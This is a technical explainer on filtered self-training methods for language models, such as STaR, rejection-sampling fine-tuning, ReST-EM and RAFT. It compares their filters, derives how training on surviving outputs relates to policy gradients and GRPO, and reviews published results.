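# Training on outputs that pass a filter: how surviving selection differs from maximizing reward

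## How filtered self-training works

Filtered self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model with its own outputs. A developer gives the model many prompts, tests each answer, and trains the model further on only the answers that pass. Researchers proposed the best-known versions between 2017 and 2023, under names such as expert iteration, STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and RAFT. Developers still use them in 2026, mostly as one stage of a longer training process.

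Filtered self-training keeps the outputs that pass a filter and drops the rest. Like reinforcement learning in general, it is usually described as teaching a model to get a high score, but that description may fit some filters and not others, so each filter has to be examined closely. An answer that only just passes can enter the training data on the same terms as an excellent one, and a perfect answer can be left out because the data already holds enough perfect answers to the same question.

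Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and its answer is one draw from that distribution. Viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, the model is called a policy. A score is the number that a judge gives to an output. The judge may be a verifier, a program that marks an output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, for instance by comparing its final answer with a known one or by running its code against tests. Or the judge may be a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons to give any output a graded score. The filter is the rule that decides which outputs become training data, based on the score alone or on the score and other factors. An output that passes the filter is a survivor. Training on a survivor changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the survivor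 becomes more probable, and usually similar outputs do too. This change is called reinforcement.

### The loop

The methods share a loop:

1. Sample: draw one or more outputs from the current policy for each training prompt.
2. Check: give each output a score.
3. Keep: apply the filter, and put each survivor into a training set together with its prompt.
4. Fine-tune: train the model on that set just as one would on examples by human writers, raising the probability of each survivor.
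5. Repeat from step 1 with the new model, or stop.

Here is a made-up run with one prompt and eight samples. The prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and the verifier checks only the final answer. The last column shows scores a reward model might give the same outputs.

| Output | Working | Answer | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17×20 + 17×4 = 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | 0.81 |
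| 2 | 17×25 − 17 = 425 − 17 | 418 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 17×20 + 17×4 = 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 24×10 + 24×7 = 240 + 168 | 408 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 17×20 + 17×4 = 340 + 64 | 404 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 17×20 + 17×4 = 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 24×10 + 24×7 = 240 + 148 | 388 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 17×25 − 17 = 425 − 25 | 400 | 0 | 0.40 |

Of the eight outputs, half split 24 into 20 and 4, a quarter split 17 into 10 and 7, and a quarter multiply by 25 and subtract 17. Among the four that pass (outputs 1, 3, 4 and 6), the proportions are three quarters, one quarter and zero. Fine-tuning moves the model towards these proportions, so it will split 24 more often and multiply by 25 less often, although that method is sound and only the subtraction went wrong. Output 5 missed by 4 and output 7 by 20, but the filter excludes both from the training set.

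If the policy produces output y with probability p(y), and the verifier scores it r(y), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then y's expected share of the survivors is p(y)·r(y)/P. Here P is the policy's pass probability on that prompt, the total probability of all outputs that pass. In the example, the best estimate of P is 4/8.

With a filter this simple, "get a high score" is a fair description of the training. A policy's average score on a prompt equals its pass probability, so raising one raises the other. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu et al., 2022), an early application of the loop to language models, explained the link with reinforcement learning. A policy gradient, the basic update in reinforcement learning, weights each output by its reward. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers get no weight, and the policy trains only on correct ones. Training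 on filtered outputs starts to differ from maximizing the score when the score has degrees that the filter ignores, or when the filter selects on something other than the score. Most methods in use do one or the other.

### What each method keeps

Expert iteration, the oldest of the methods, has no pass mark. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they trained a neural network, the apprentice, to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The apprentice learned from the expert, a tree search program that simulates thousands of continuations from a position (10,000 in most of their tests) and spends more of them on moves that look promising. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from those positions, and a new apprentice learns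 to imitate what the search found. The new apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

Every position yields a training example, regardless of the game's outcome. Anthony and colleagues also compared training the apprentice to predict the move the search explored most with training it to predict the proportion of simulations each move received. The two networks predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on proportions played about 50 Elo points better (Elo is the rating scale used in chess). Their explanation is that training on proportions penalises a mistake between two nearly equal moves less than a serious one. A pass/fail filter would discard this graded information.

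In theorem proving, where programs such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, "expert iteration" now usually means sampling proofs and training on those the checker accepts. *Prover Agent* (2025) describes it as repeatedly running model-written proofs through a formal verifier to collect training examples. Zelikman and colleagues took their inspiration from the Hex work but recognized that their method differs, because its "expert" is the check against the known answer and never improves.

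STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) generates one answer per question. The model writes out its reasoning, choosing the most probable next token each time (greedy decoding), and the reasoning is kept for training if the final answer is right. With this filter alone, questions the model gets wrong supply no training data, so progress ends once the model stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a step they call rationalization. For each failed question, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning that leads to it. If that attempt ended in the correct answer, they trained on the reasoning with the hint removed from the prompt, as though the model had found it unaided.

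The base model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Rationalization, which gives the model the correct answer as a hint, raised the share of training questions it could learn from on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, from 69.7% to 86.7%. Accuracy on the held-out development set rose from 68.8% to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model after ordinary training on bare answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. A rationalized output passes the filter with the help of a hint that its training prompt omits, so it is a poor guide to what the model could do alone.

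Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, left out the hint and drew many more samples. They first fine-tuned a model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then had it attempt each training question 100 times. They discarded attempts with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model once on the combined set. This method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), raised the GSM8K accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 35.9% to 41.7%.

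In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) extended the single pass to several rounds, a method they called ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions for each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 64 for each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks, then kept up to ten correct solutions per problem. They left out rationalization because in early trials it produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. More rounds helped on MATH, where Google's PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On APPS, a second round made the model worse, and they suspect that it had overfitted the smaller set of problems.

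No verifier can mark a chat reply right or wrong, so developers of chat models turned to filtering replies with reward models. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) sampled K replies to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, fine-tuned the current model on the kept replies, and repeated until the reward stopped rising. This selection rule is generally called best-of-n. To survive, a reply must beat the best score among the other replies to the same prompt, so a mediocre reply survives if the rest are worse, and an excellent one is dropped if another scores slightly higher. Dong and colleagues point out that their filter uses only the ranking of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would leave the survivors unchanged.

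Meta used the same rule to train the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023). For each prompt, its researchers sampled K answers from the most recent version of the model and fine-tuned on the one that their best available reward model ranked first. They sampled only from the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers. The early versions relied on this method alone, and later ones added PPO, which was then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for chat models.

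Applied to the eight multiplication outputs, these rules produce quite different training sets.

| Method | Outputs sampled per prompt | What would survive from the eight | Starting weights in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | the single greedy answer, if correct | original model |
| RFT | 100 | one of 1, 3 and 6, plus 4 | one round only |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | 1, 3, 4 and 6 (the cap is ten) | original model |
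| RAFT | K | 4 | current model |
| *Llama 2* | K | 4 | original model |

When a verifier marks outputs only as right or wrong, best-of-n selection is mostly the same as a fixed pass mark, because all correct outputs tie for the highest reward. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used such a verifier to run RAFT on mathematics problems in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, and they typically kept all the correct outputs.

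### Restarting or continuing

After each round, a developer can either restart from the original model or continue training the model that produced the surviving outputs. With a restart, that round's model affects the next one only through those outputs. Continuing also carries over its weights, including changes that none of the current surviving outputs support.

STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model each round to avoid overfitting and drift, while RAFT and a later variant, *B-STaR* (2024), continue training the current model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on a PaLM 2 model. Results were about equal on APPS, the benchmark they trained on, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSTaR* that continuing raised STaR's accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%, averaged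 over their experiments, and cut computation by 16.4%. Both findings can be right, because Koh and colleagues measured accuracy on new questions from the benchmarks they trained on, while Singh and colleagues saw the benefit of restarting on a benchmark they had not trained on.

Restarting can cause forgetting. Meta trained its third version only on samples from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The researchers then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training set. They report that this fixed the problem but give no figures. Anthony and colleagues had also pooled data across rounds, because tree search is slow and discarding its results each time wasted computation.

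### Removing duplicates

A fluent model that answers the same question 100 times will mostly repeat the same solution. In the experiments on rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the number of distinct correct solutions, rather than the total number of correct ones, predicted how much a model gained. LLaMA-7B produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question, of which only 5.25 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct solutions but only 2.78 distinct ones, and RFT did not improve its accuracy (54.6% before, 54.5% after). When Yuan and colleagues kept the duplicates in the training data, accuracy was similar, and three of the four models they compared did better without them, after far less training.

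Removing duplicates also changes what training reinforces. In the multiplication example, the plain filter kept three outputs that split 24 and one that splits 17. Removing duplicates leaves one of each, so splitting 17, which failed half the time, now has the same weight in the data as splitting 24, which failed a quarter of the time. A policy gains more from this filter by having several ways to pass than by passing often in one way, which already differs from maximizing the score.

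Researchers have to judge what counts as a duplicate. Yuan and colleagues treated 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different because they thought a model should learn that the order can change. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), others keep the surviving outputs varied by using edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another.

### Capping the survivors per prompt

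Suppose the model passes one prompt 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a developer draws eight samples for each. Without a cap, the easy prompt yields 7.2 survivors on average and the hard one 0.8, a ratio of nine to one. With a cap of two survivors per prompt, the easy prompt almost always yields two and the hard one averages about 0.76, so the ratio falls to about 2.6 to one. Singh and colleagues introduced their cap of ten to keep easy problems from dominating the data. A cap doesn't help with prompts the model never solves, because they have no survivors to keep.

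The imbalance also builds up from round to round. Koh and colleagues counted how often STaR trained on each question of ARC-C, a science exam benchmark, over ten rounds. It trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. The pattern persisted across six datasets, where 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter and 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later. This happens because the outputs that pass the filter are mostly answers to questions the model can already solve.

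AdaSTaR changes which questions the model attempts. It prioritizes the questions sampled least recently and, among those, the ones the model got wrong most often. While the model is weak, AdaSTaR mixes in easier questions. It matched or beat every alternative tested on all six benchmarks and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative.

However, when Koh and colleagues favoured hard questions without mixing in easier ones, GPT-4o, acting as judge, found 9% more survivors with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, and average accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.3%. Nearly all of the fall came from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, where accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 52.4%. On the other five benchmarks, accuracy changed by less than two points. This is weak evidence for a general rule about difficulty, but it does show that some combinations of filter and task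 can sharply reduce accuracy.

Some developers filter whole prompts. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a project on models for robots, samples several answers to each prompt, drops the prompts where no answer is right, and limits the share of prompts where every answer is right. Most of the training then happens on prompts that the model sometimes solves.

### Where developers use it in 2025 and 2026

Larger reinforcement learning runs have taken over much of the work of the methods from before 2025, but the loop is still used as a stage within those pipelines. Koh and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two prominent Chinese reasoning models of early 2025, were each trained with a STaR stage, and that Kimi's developers also used STaR to enlarge their fine-tuning data. It is hard to establish how the leading laboratories set up such stages. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning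 from Human Feedback* (2025), the literature poorly documents which prompts to use, how to choose the reward model and where in the sequence to put the filtered stage.

Filtered self-training is most explicit in theorem proving, because a proof checker is a nearly ideal verifier. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025), each round runs about ten million tree searches and trains on the individual steps of the successful proofs, combining the tree search of the Hex work with a pass/fail filter. *Compile to Compress* (2026) applies expert iteration to a prover that repairs its own failed proofs, and trains on the successful repairs. *OptProver* (2026) reports the largest improvement in the first round and smaller ones in later rounds.

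The filter in *ProofOptimizer* (2025) requires more than correctness. The model makes four attempts to shorten an existing proof, and the filter picks the shortest one that Lean accepts. That attempt enters the training set only if it is at most 80% as long as the original proof.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. On software tasks, it means discarding every run whose code change fails the tests. The paper uses the method for distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for distillation, in mathematics. The filter works the same way in distillation, but the surviving outputs no longer show what the trained model can do itself.

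That last property is why some developers insist on self-generated data. In *ActICL* (2026), each model trains only on its own full-score runs, which keeps training within behaviour it can already produce, and uses at most two runs per query. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), on ranking items for recommendation, samples eight outputs per prompt and keeps only the first that passes the filter, the strictest possible cap.

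How much the filtered stage adds depends on the model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) puts this stage between learning from a teacher and DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.8 points for a 27-billion-parameter model, the latter close to the limit of what the test could detect. The larger model already scored 79.0% before the filtered stage, so it had less left to learn from its own successes. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that weaker models gain more, but Singh and colleagues saw slightly larger gains for the larger PaLM 2 model.

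Current filters typically select on more than the score. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project that trains models to write weather reports, a run qualifies if its answer gets full credit from the verifier, it called the required tool, and its output has the right format. The filter then keeps at most two qualifying runs per question, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. The 27-billion-parameter model earned full credit with the required tool in 55.0% of its runs and the 4-billion-parameter one in 31.7%, so many questions had more than two qualifying runs. Because those runs all had the same perfect score, errors, turns and length determined which ones the model learned from.

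## What one surviving output does to the weights

Once an output passes the filter, its score no longer affects training. The fine-tuning step gives every surviving prompt-answer pair the same weight, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes as "a weight of one". A short calculation shows how this changes the model and how far training on survivors is the same as reinforcement learning.

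### The loss and its gradient

Fine-tuning on survivors minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the policy makes the survivors more probable:

loss = −(1/N) × (sum of log p(y) over the N survivors)

As before, p(y) is the policy's probability of producing output y. A language model writes one token at a time, so log p(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of y's tokens. The gradient ∇log p(y) lists how fast log p(y) changes with each weight. Training on one surviving output y adds a small multiple of ∇log p(y) to the weights.

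To find the average effect, suppose that the outputs are fresh draws from the current policy, with r(y) again 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. One draw contributes r(y)·∇log p(y). Its expected value works out in three steps:

1. The policy draws y with probability p(y), so the expected contribution is the sum of p(y)·r(y)·∇log p(y) over all possible outputs.
2. By the rules of calculus, ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y)/p(y). The p(y) cancels and leaves the sum of r(y)·∇p(y).
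3. The verdict r(y) does not depend on the weights, so this sum is the gradient of the total probability of all passing outputs. That total is the pass probability P, and the expected contribution is ∇P.

So the average first step moves the weights in the direction that raises the pass probability P fastest. P is also the average reward when a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so ∇P is the policy gradient that REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates. The loss divides by the number of survivors, which changes only the length of the step. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the first gradient on the survivors is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate.

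Because of the cancellation in step 2, rare successes aren't at a disadvantage in this calculation. A passing output with a probability of 0.001 seldom appears in the training data, but when it does, the gradient of its log-probability is large relative to its probability, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Training on surviving outputs matches the policy gradient when the outputs are drawn at random and the model takes a single gradient step. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that STaR meets neither condition, since it uses greedy decoding and takes many gradient steps on each batch of surviving outputs.

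### Pooling survivors or averaging them per prompt

With many prompts, a developer can pool all the survivors into one set, which gives every survivor the same weight. The expected step then raises the average of P over the prompts. Alternatively, the developer can first average the gradients of each prompt's survivors, which gives every prompt with a survivor the same weight.

A random survivor is output y with probability p(y)·r(y)/P. Repeating the three steps above with this probability gives ∇P/P, which is the gradient of log P. Averaging per prompt therefore multiplies each prompt's ∇P by 1/P. This multiplier is 100 for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time and about 1.1 for one that it solves 90% of the time.

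The multiplier reaches the full factor of 100 only if the hard prompt always has a surviving output. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analyze the case where a developer samples M outputs per prompt and skips the prompts where all of them fail. The objective then approaches log P as M grows, and the multiplier is (1 − (1 − P)^M)/P, which never exceeds M. They also describe a version that follows log P exactly by sampling each prompt until it has a set number of correct answers. With 32 samples per prompt, as in *Beyond Human Data* on MATH, the multipliers are as follows.

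| Treatment of survivors | Prompt solved 1% of the time | Prompt solved 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1 | 1 |
| Pooled, at most ten random survivors per prompt | 1 | 0.35 |
| Averaged per prompt, 32 samples | 27.5 | 1.1 |
| Averaged per prompt, sampling until one passes | 100 | 1.1 |

Capping the number of survivors kept per prompt is a mild form of per-prompt averaging. A cap of one is equivalent to per-prompt averaging in expectation, because the expected gradient of one randomly chosen survivor is the mean gradient of all the survivors for that prompt.

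These multipliers act on ∇P, which is itself small for prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves. If a policy can change only one number for each prompt, the log-odds of passing, then raising that number increases P at the rate P(1 − P), which is 0.0099 when P is 1%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Pooled training therefore pushes hardest on prompts that the model solves about half the time. Per-prompt averaging changes the rate to 1 − P, which is 0.99 at 1% and 0.1 at 90%, so it pushes hardest on prompts that the model rarely solves.

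For a single prompt, maximizing the pass probability P and maximizing log P are the same goal, since P and log P rise together. The choice matters when there are many prompts because they share the model's weights, and a change that raises P on one prompt can lower it on another. Davis and Recht note that a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum either way, with a pass probability of 1 on every prompt. They see no reason to prefer log P, or any other rescaling, to P itself, and they say the practical effect of rescaling over many prompts is hard to guess.

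### Four outputs and a pass mark

The derivation so far used scores of 0 or 1, but a reward model can also give graded scores. Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs, scored 10, 7, 6 and 3, and an output needs at least 6 to pass. If the model trains on the survivors until it imitates them perfectly, each survivor's new probability is its old one divided by P, the total probability of passing, which is 0.6 here. If the model instead trains on all four outputs, each weighted by its score, each output's new probability is its old one times its score, divided by the average score, 5.5.

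| Output | Score | Old probability | Imitating survivors | Growth | Weighting by score | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 1.67 | 0.182 | 1.82 |
| B | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.382 | 1.27 |
| C | 6 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 1.67 | 0.218 | 1.09 |
| D | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.55 |

Filtering outputs and weighting them by score are two cases of the same update rule. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) write an output's new probability as its old probability times its expected reward, divided by the average reward. A reward of 1 or 0 gives the filter, and using the score as the reward gives reward-weighted regression, which *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) analyses. Singh and colleagues cover the same two cases with a training objective that weights each output by a function of its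 score. The function can be the score itself or a test of whether the score exceeds a threshold.

The filter multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by 1.67, although A scores four points above the mark and C only meets it. Raising A's score from 10 to 100 would not change the filter's results, but under score weighting it would raise A's new probability from 0.18 to 0.69. Near the mark, the filter is more sensitive than score weighting. If C's score fell from 6 to 5.9, the filter would cut C's probability to zero and raise A and B to 0.25 and 0.75, while score weighting would shift each probability by at most 0.003.

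The average score rises from 5.5 to 7.17 when the model imitates the survivors, but only to 6.45 when it trains on all four outputs weighted by score. The filter does better here because it removes D completely. Score weighting also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 to every score leaves the order and the gaps unchanged, but A's growth factor falls from 1.82 to 1.04 and D's rises from 0.55 to 0.98, so training would barely change the policy. The filter's results don't change if the pass mark also rises by 100.

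A filter can preserve differences between scores if it passes each output with a probability that depends on its score. Russo treats a score between 0 and 1 as the chance that an output counts as a success. In the example, A would always pass, B would pass 70% of the time, C 60% and D 30%, and the survivors would on average have exactly the score-weighted proportions. A hard pass mark preserves only whether each score was high enough to pass.

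This holds for a single output with a given score. But a way of producing outputs, such as a method of solving a problem, can pass on some tries and fail on others, and the filter grades it by its pass rate. In the multiplication example of the previous section, splitting 24 passed three quarters of the time, compared with half of all attempts, so the rule multiplies that method's share by 1.5. A larger margin helps a method only if it makes the method more likely to pass next time.

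When pass rates are close, one round of filtering makes little difference. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy that picks each equally often. After perfectly imitating the successes, the policy picks the options 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. That closes only 1% of the gap to a policy that always picks the better option.

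### What happens to the failures

The loss contains no term for output D. D's probability falls because the four probabilities must sum to one, so any probability the survivors gain comes from the other outputs.

A policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each output shows the mechanism. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Training on an output raises its logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that other output's own probability. A step on A alone therefore changes the logits of A, B, C and D in the proportions +0.9, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. The logits of B and C fall in that step even though both outputs would pass the filter. They rise again when B and C appear in the training data, but D fails the filter and never appears there.

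A failed output therefore has the same effect on the weights as one the model did not sample. Neither has a term in the loss, and both lose probability to the survivors. The verifier's finding that D is wrong affects training only by keeping D out of the data.

In a real language model, outputs share weights and often whole stretches of text, so training on the survivors can make a failed output more likely. Output 5 in the multiplication example had the same opening as three survivors and went wrong only at the end, where it wrote 340 + 64 instead of 340 + 68. Before training, half of the outputs began this way and a quarter of those made the error, so the wrong answer had a probability of 0.125. Training on the survivors makes the opening more common and the error less common. Suppose the opening has reached a probability of 0.75, its share among the survivors, but the error rate after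 that opening has fallen only from one in four to one in five. The wrong answer then has a probability of 0.15. With enough further training on the same survivors, the error would disappear, because survivors with this opening always continue with 68.

A reinforcement learning method that gives failed outputs a negative reward does lower their probability. Xiong and colleagues use +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and describe the update as fine-tuning on the correct answers and unlearning the wrong ones. On average, though, the first update is not fundamentally different from one that trains only on the correct answers.

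### Adding a baseline

Most reinforcement learning methods for language models subtract a baseline from each reward, usually an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Outputs that score above the average get a positive weight in the update, and those that score below it get a negative weight.

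Subtracting a constant baseline b takes b·∇log p(y) away from each output's contribution. By the same cancellation as before, the expected value of this term is b times the gradient of the sum of all p(y). That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the baseline doesn't change the average contribution.

In the four-output example with a 0/1 reward, setting the baseline b to the pass probability, 0.6, gives a passing output a weight of 0.4 and a failing one −0.6. Multiplying each weight by the output's probability gives the expected changes in the logits: +0.04 for A, +0.12 for B, +0.08 for C and −0.24 for D. Training on the survivors alone, without a baseline, gives the same four numbers. D's logit falls by 0.24 in both cases, but with the baseline the update pushes D down directly, while without it D falls because the updates on the survivors lower it.

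The same reasoning covers rewards of +1 and −1. They equal twice the 0/1 reward, minus 1, so the expected step is 2∇P, which has the same direction and twice the length.

GRPO's baseline isn't quite a constant, since each output's own reward is part of the group average. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that this biases the baseline, and that averaging only the other outputs' rewards avoids the problem. The bias is harmless for a 0/1 reward because, by the formulas of Davis and Recht, it multiplies the expected step by 1 − 1/M, where M is the group size, without changing its direction. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8.

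GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which does change the relative weight of prompts. In the idealized case of a large group, the division multiplies a prompt's ∇P by 1/√(P(1 − P)). This multiplier is about 10 for a prompt with a 1% pass rate, 2 at 50%, 3.3 at 90% and 10 at 99%. GRPO therefore raises the arcsine of √P, which Davis and Recht list with log P as a rescaling of P.

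### Repeated steps and small samples

With a pass/fail score, the expected first steps of filtering and reinforcement learning on any one prompt have the same direction, though their sizes may differ. The two methods still train measurably different models, as Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* when they dropped the below-average outputs from GRPO. The difference must come from graded scores, which a filter reduces to pass or fail, from repeated steps on the same samples, or from the noise of small samples.

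Fine-tuning normally takes many steps on one set of survivors, because generating and checking new outputs requires far more compute than another pass over old ones. The first step changes the policy, but the survivors still come from the old one. Later steps move the policy towards a fixed target, the old policy restricted to the outputs that pass. As Russo puts it, they are no longer policy gradient steps for the current policy. Taking one step per batch and then sampling again turns the procedure into REINFORCE.

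In the four-output example, training on a fixed set of survivors and following the policy gradient with fresh samples lead to different policies. Training on fixed survivors raises the probability of every passing output by the same factor of 1.67, but only by the end of training. After one small step, B has grown twice as fast as A in relative terms, because it appears three times as often in the data. Further steps correct this by pulling the policy back towards the data's fixed proportions of one part A, three parts B and two parts C. With fresh samples, B appears more often in the next batch as it becomes more common, so it gains further. For the policy with one logit per output, following the exact policy gradient until 90% of outputs pass gives probabilities of about 0.11, 0.53, 0.26 and 0.10. B's share of the passing outputs has grown from 50% to 59%. The 0/1 reward does not favour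 A for being the best of the four, and A's share has fallen from 17% to 12%.

Kruszewski and colleagues describe the filter's target more generally as the distribution that always passes and is closest to the original policy in KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This target keeps the relative probabilities of all correct outputs. Its divergence from the original policy is log(1/P), where P is the probability that the model solves the prompt, so it is about 0.5 for a prompt that the model solves 60% of the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 1% of the time. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning approaches this target while penalizing the model for leaving out any correct output. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a verifier minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets a policy concentrate on a few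 correct outputs and ignore the others.

A developer can take repeated steps on the same samples and stay close to the policy gradient by reweighting them. If B's probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.4 since sampling, each stored copy of B gets a weight of 4/3, the ratio of the new probability to the old. Xiong and colleagues added this correction to RAFT and limited how far the ratio could push an update, because large ratios make training unstable. The corrected method still trains only on survivors, but it is less like imitating a fixed target and more like ordinary reinforcement learning.

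The first updates that filtering and reward maximization make to the model's weights are equal only on average, and they can differ a lot on a single batch. Suppose seven of eight samples pass. Training on the filtered outputs reinforces those seven equally and ignores the eighth. Maximizing reward with a group-average baseline gives each passing output a weight of 1/8 and the failure a weight of −7/8, so the one failure gets as much total weight as the seven successes together.

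At a pass rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no survivor, and neither the filter nor GRPO gets any signal from them. If all eight outputs pass, GRPO gives each a weight of zero and the prompt doesn't change the model, but filtering still trains the model on all eight. This can shift the model even when it has nothing to improve. If a model always solves a prompt, using each of two methods half the time, a sample of eight might contain five answers by one method and three by the other. Imitating them would move the model towards a split of 62.5% and 37.5% purely by chance.

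## What is lost by discarding failures

On average, filtering and reinforcement learning take the same first step, so discarding failures does no harm at the start. In real training runs, which use small samples and many updates, the two methods can diverge. Several groups have trained the same model both on passing outputs alone and with GRPO, which also makes failed outputs less likely. In most of these comparisons, the model trained only on passing outputs scored lower, by 0.2 to more than ten points of accuracy.

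### Fresh samples and many problems

Xiong and colleagues found the smallest gap. They drew prompts from about 860,000 mathematics problems, and in each iteration the current model generated four new outputs for each of 1,024 prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
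| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ is RAFT with the capped reweighting of stored samples from the previous section. On the Qwen model, this correction reduced RAFT's gap to GRPO from 4.0 points to 0.2, so most of the gap came from taking several steps on increasingly outdated samples and very little from the missing failures. On the LLaMA model, it reduced the gap from 2.5 points to 0.8.

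Training on failures did not help by itself. Plain REINFORCE trained on every failure but finished 3.4 points below RAFT++ on the LLaMA model. Xiong and colleagues suggest that penalizing a whole output for a wrong final answer is too coarse. In the multiplication example, a penalty on output 5 lowers the probability of its correct opening as well as the mistake at the end, while a filter penalizes neither.

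The missing failures seemed to matter later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, RAFT++ lost entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads probability over different outputs, much faster than GRPO did. Xiong and colleagues think that a low-entropy policy rarely tries new lines of reasoning, so it learns little from its later samples. When they raised the upper limit on RAFT++'s reweighting from 1.2 to 1.28 on the LLaMA model, entropy fell less and performance later in training improved, still with no failures in the data. So failures help at least partly by adding variety, which a developer can also get in other ways.

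### Prompts where every sample fails

When all four outputs to a prompt fail, they provide no training signal under filtering or GRPO. But REINFORCE with a reward of −1 lowers the probability of all four, which shifts probability to outputs that nobody has checked.

To find out why GRPO beats REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one piece at a time on the LLaMA model. Dropping the prompts where every output failed improved the training reward most. Dropping the prompts where every output passed had little effect, and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring the prompts where every output failed.

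One of their results does not fit this well. Subtracting the prompt's average reward also gives an all-failing group a weight of zero, yet the variant that did only this was no better than plain REINFORCE and moved further from the original model. Still, when every output to a prompt fails, those outputs contribute nothing to training under GRPO or under a filter, so the two methods treat failures differently only when some outputs to the same prompt passed.

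### Reinforcing successes or penalizing failures

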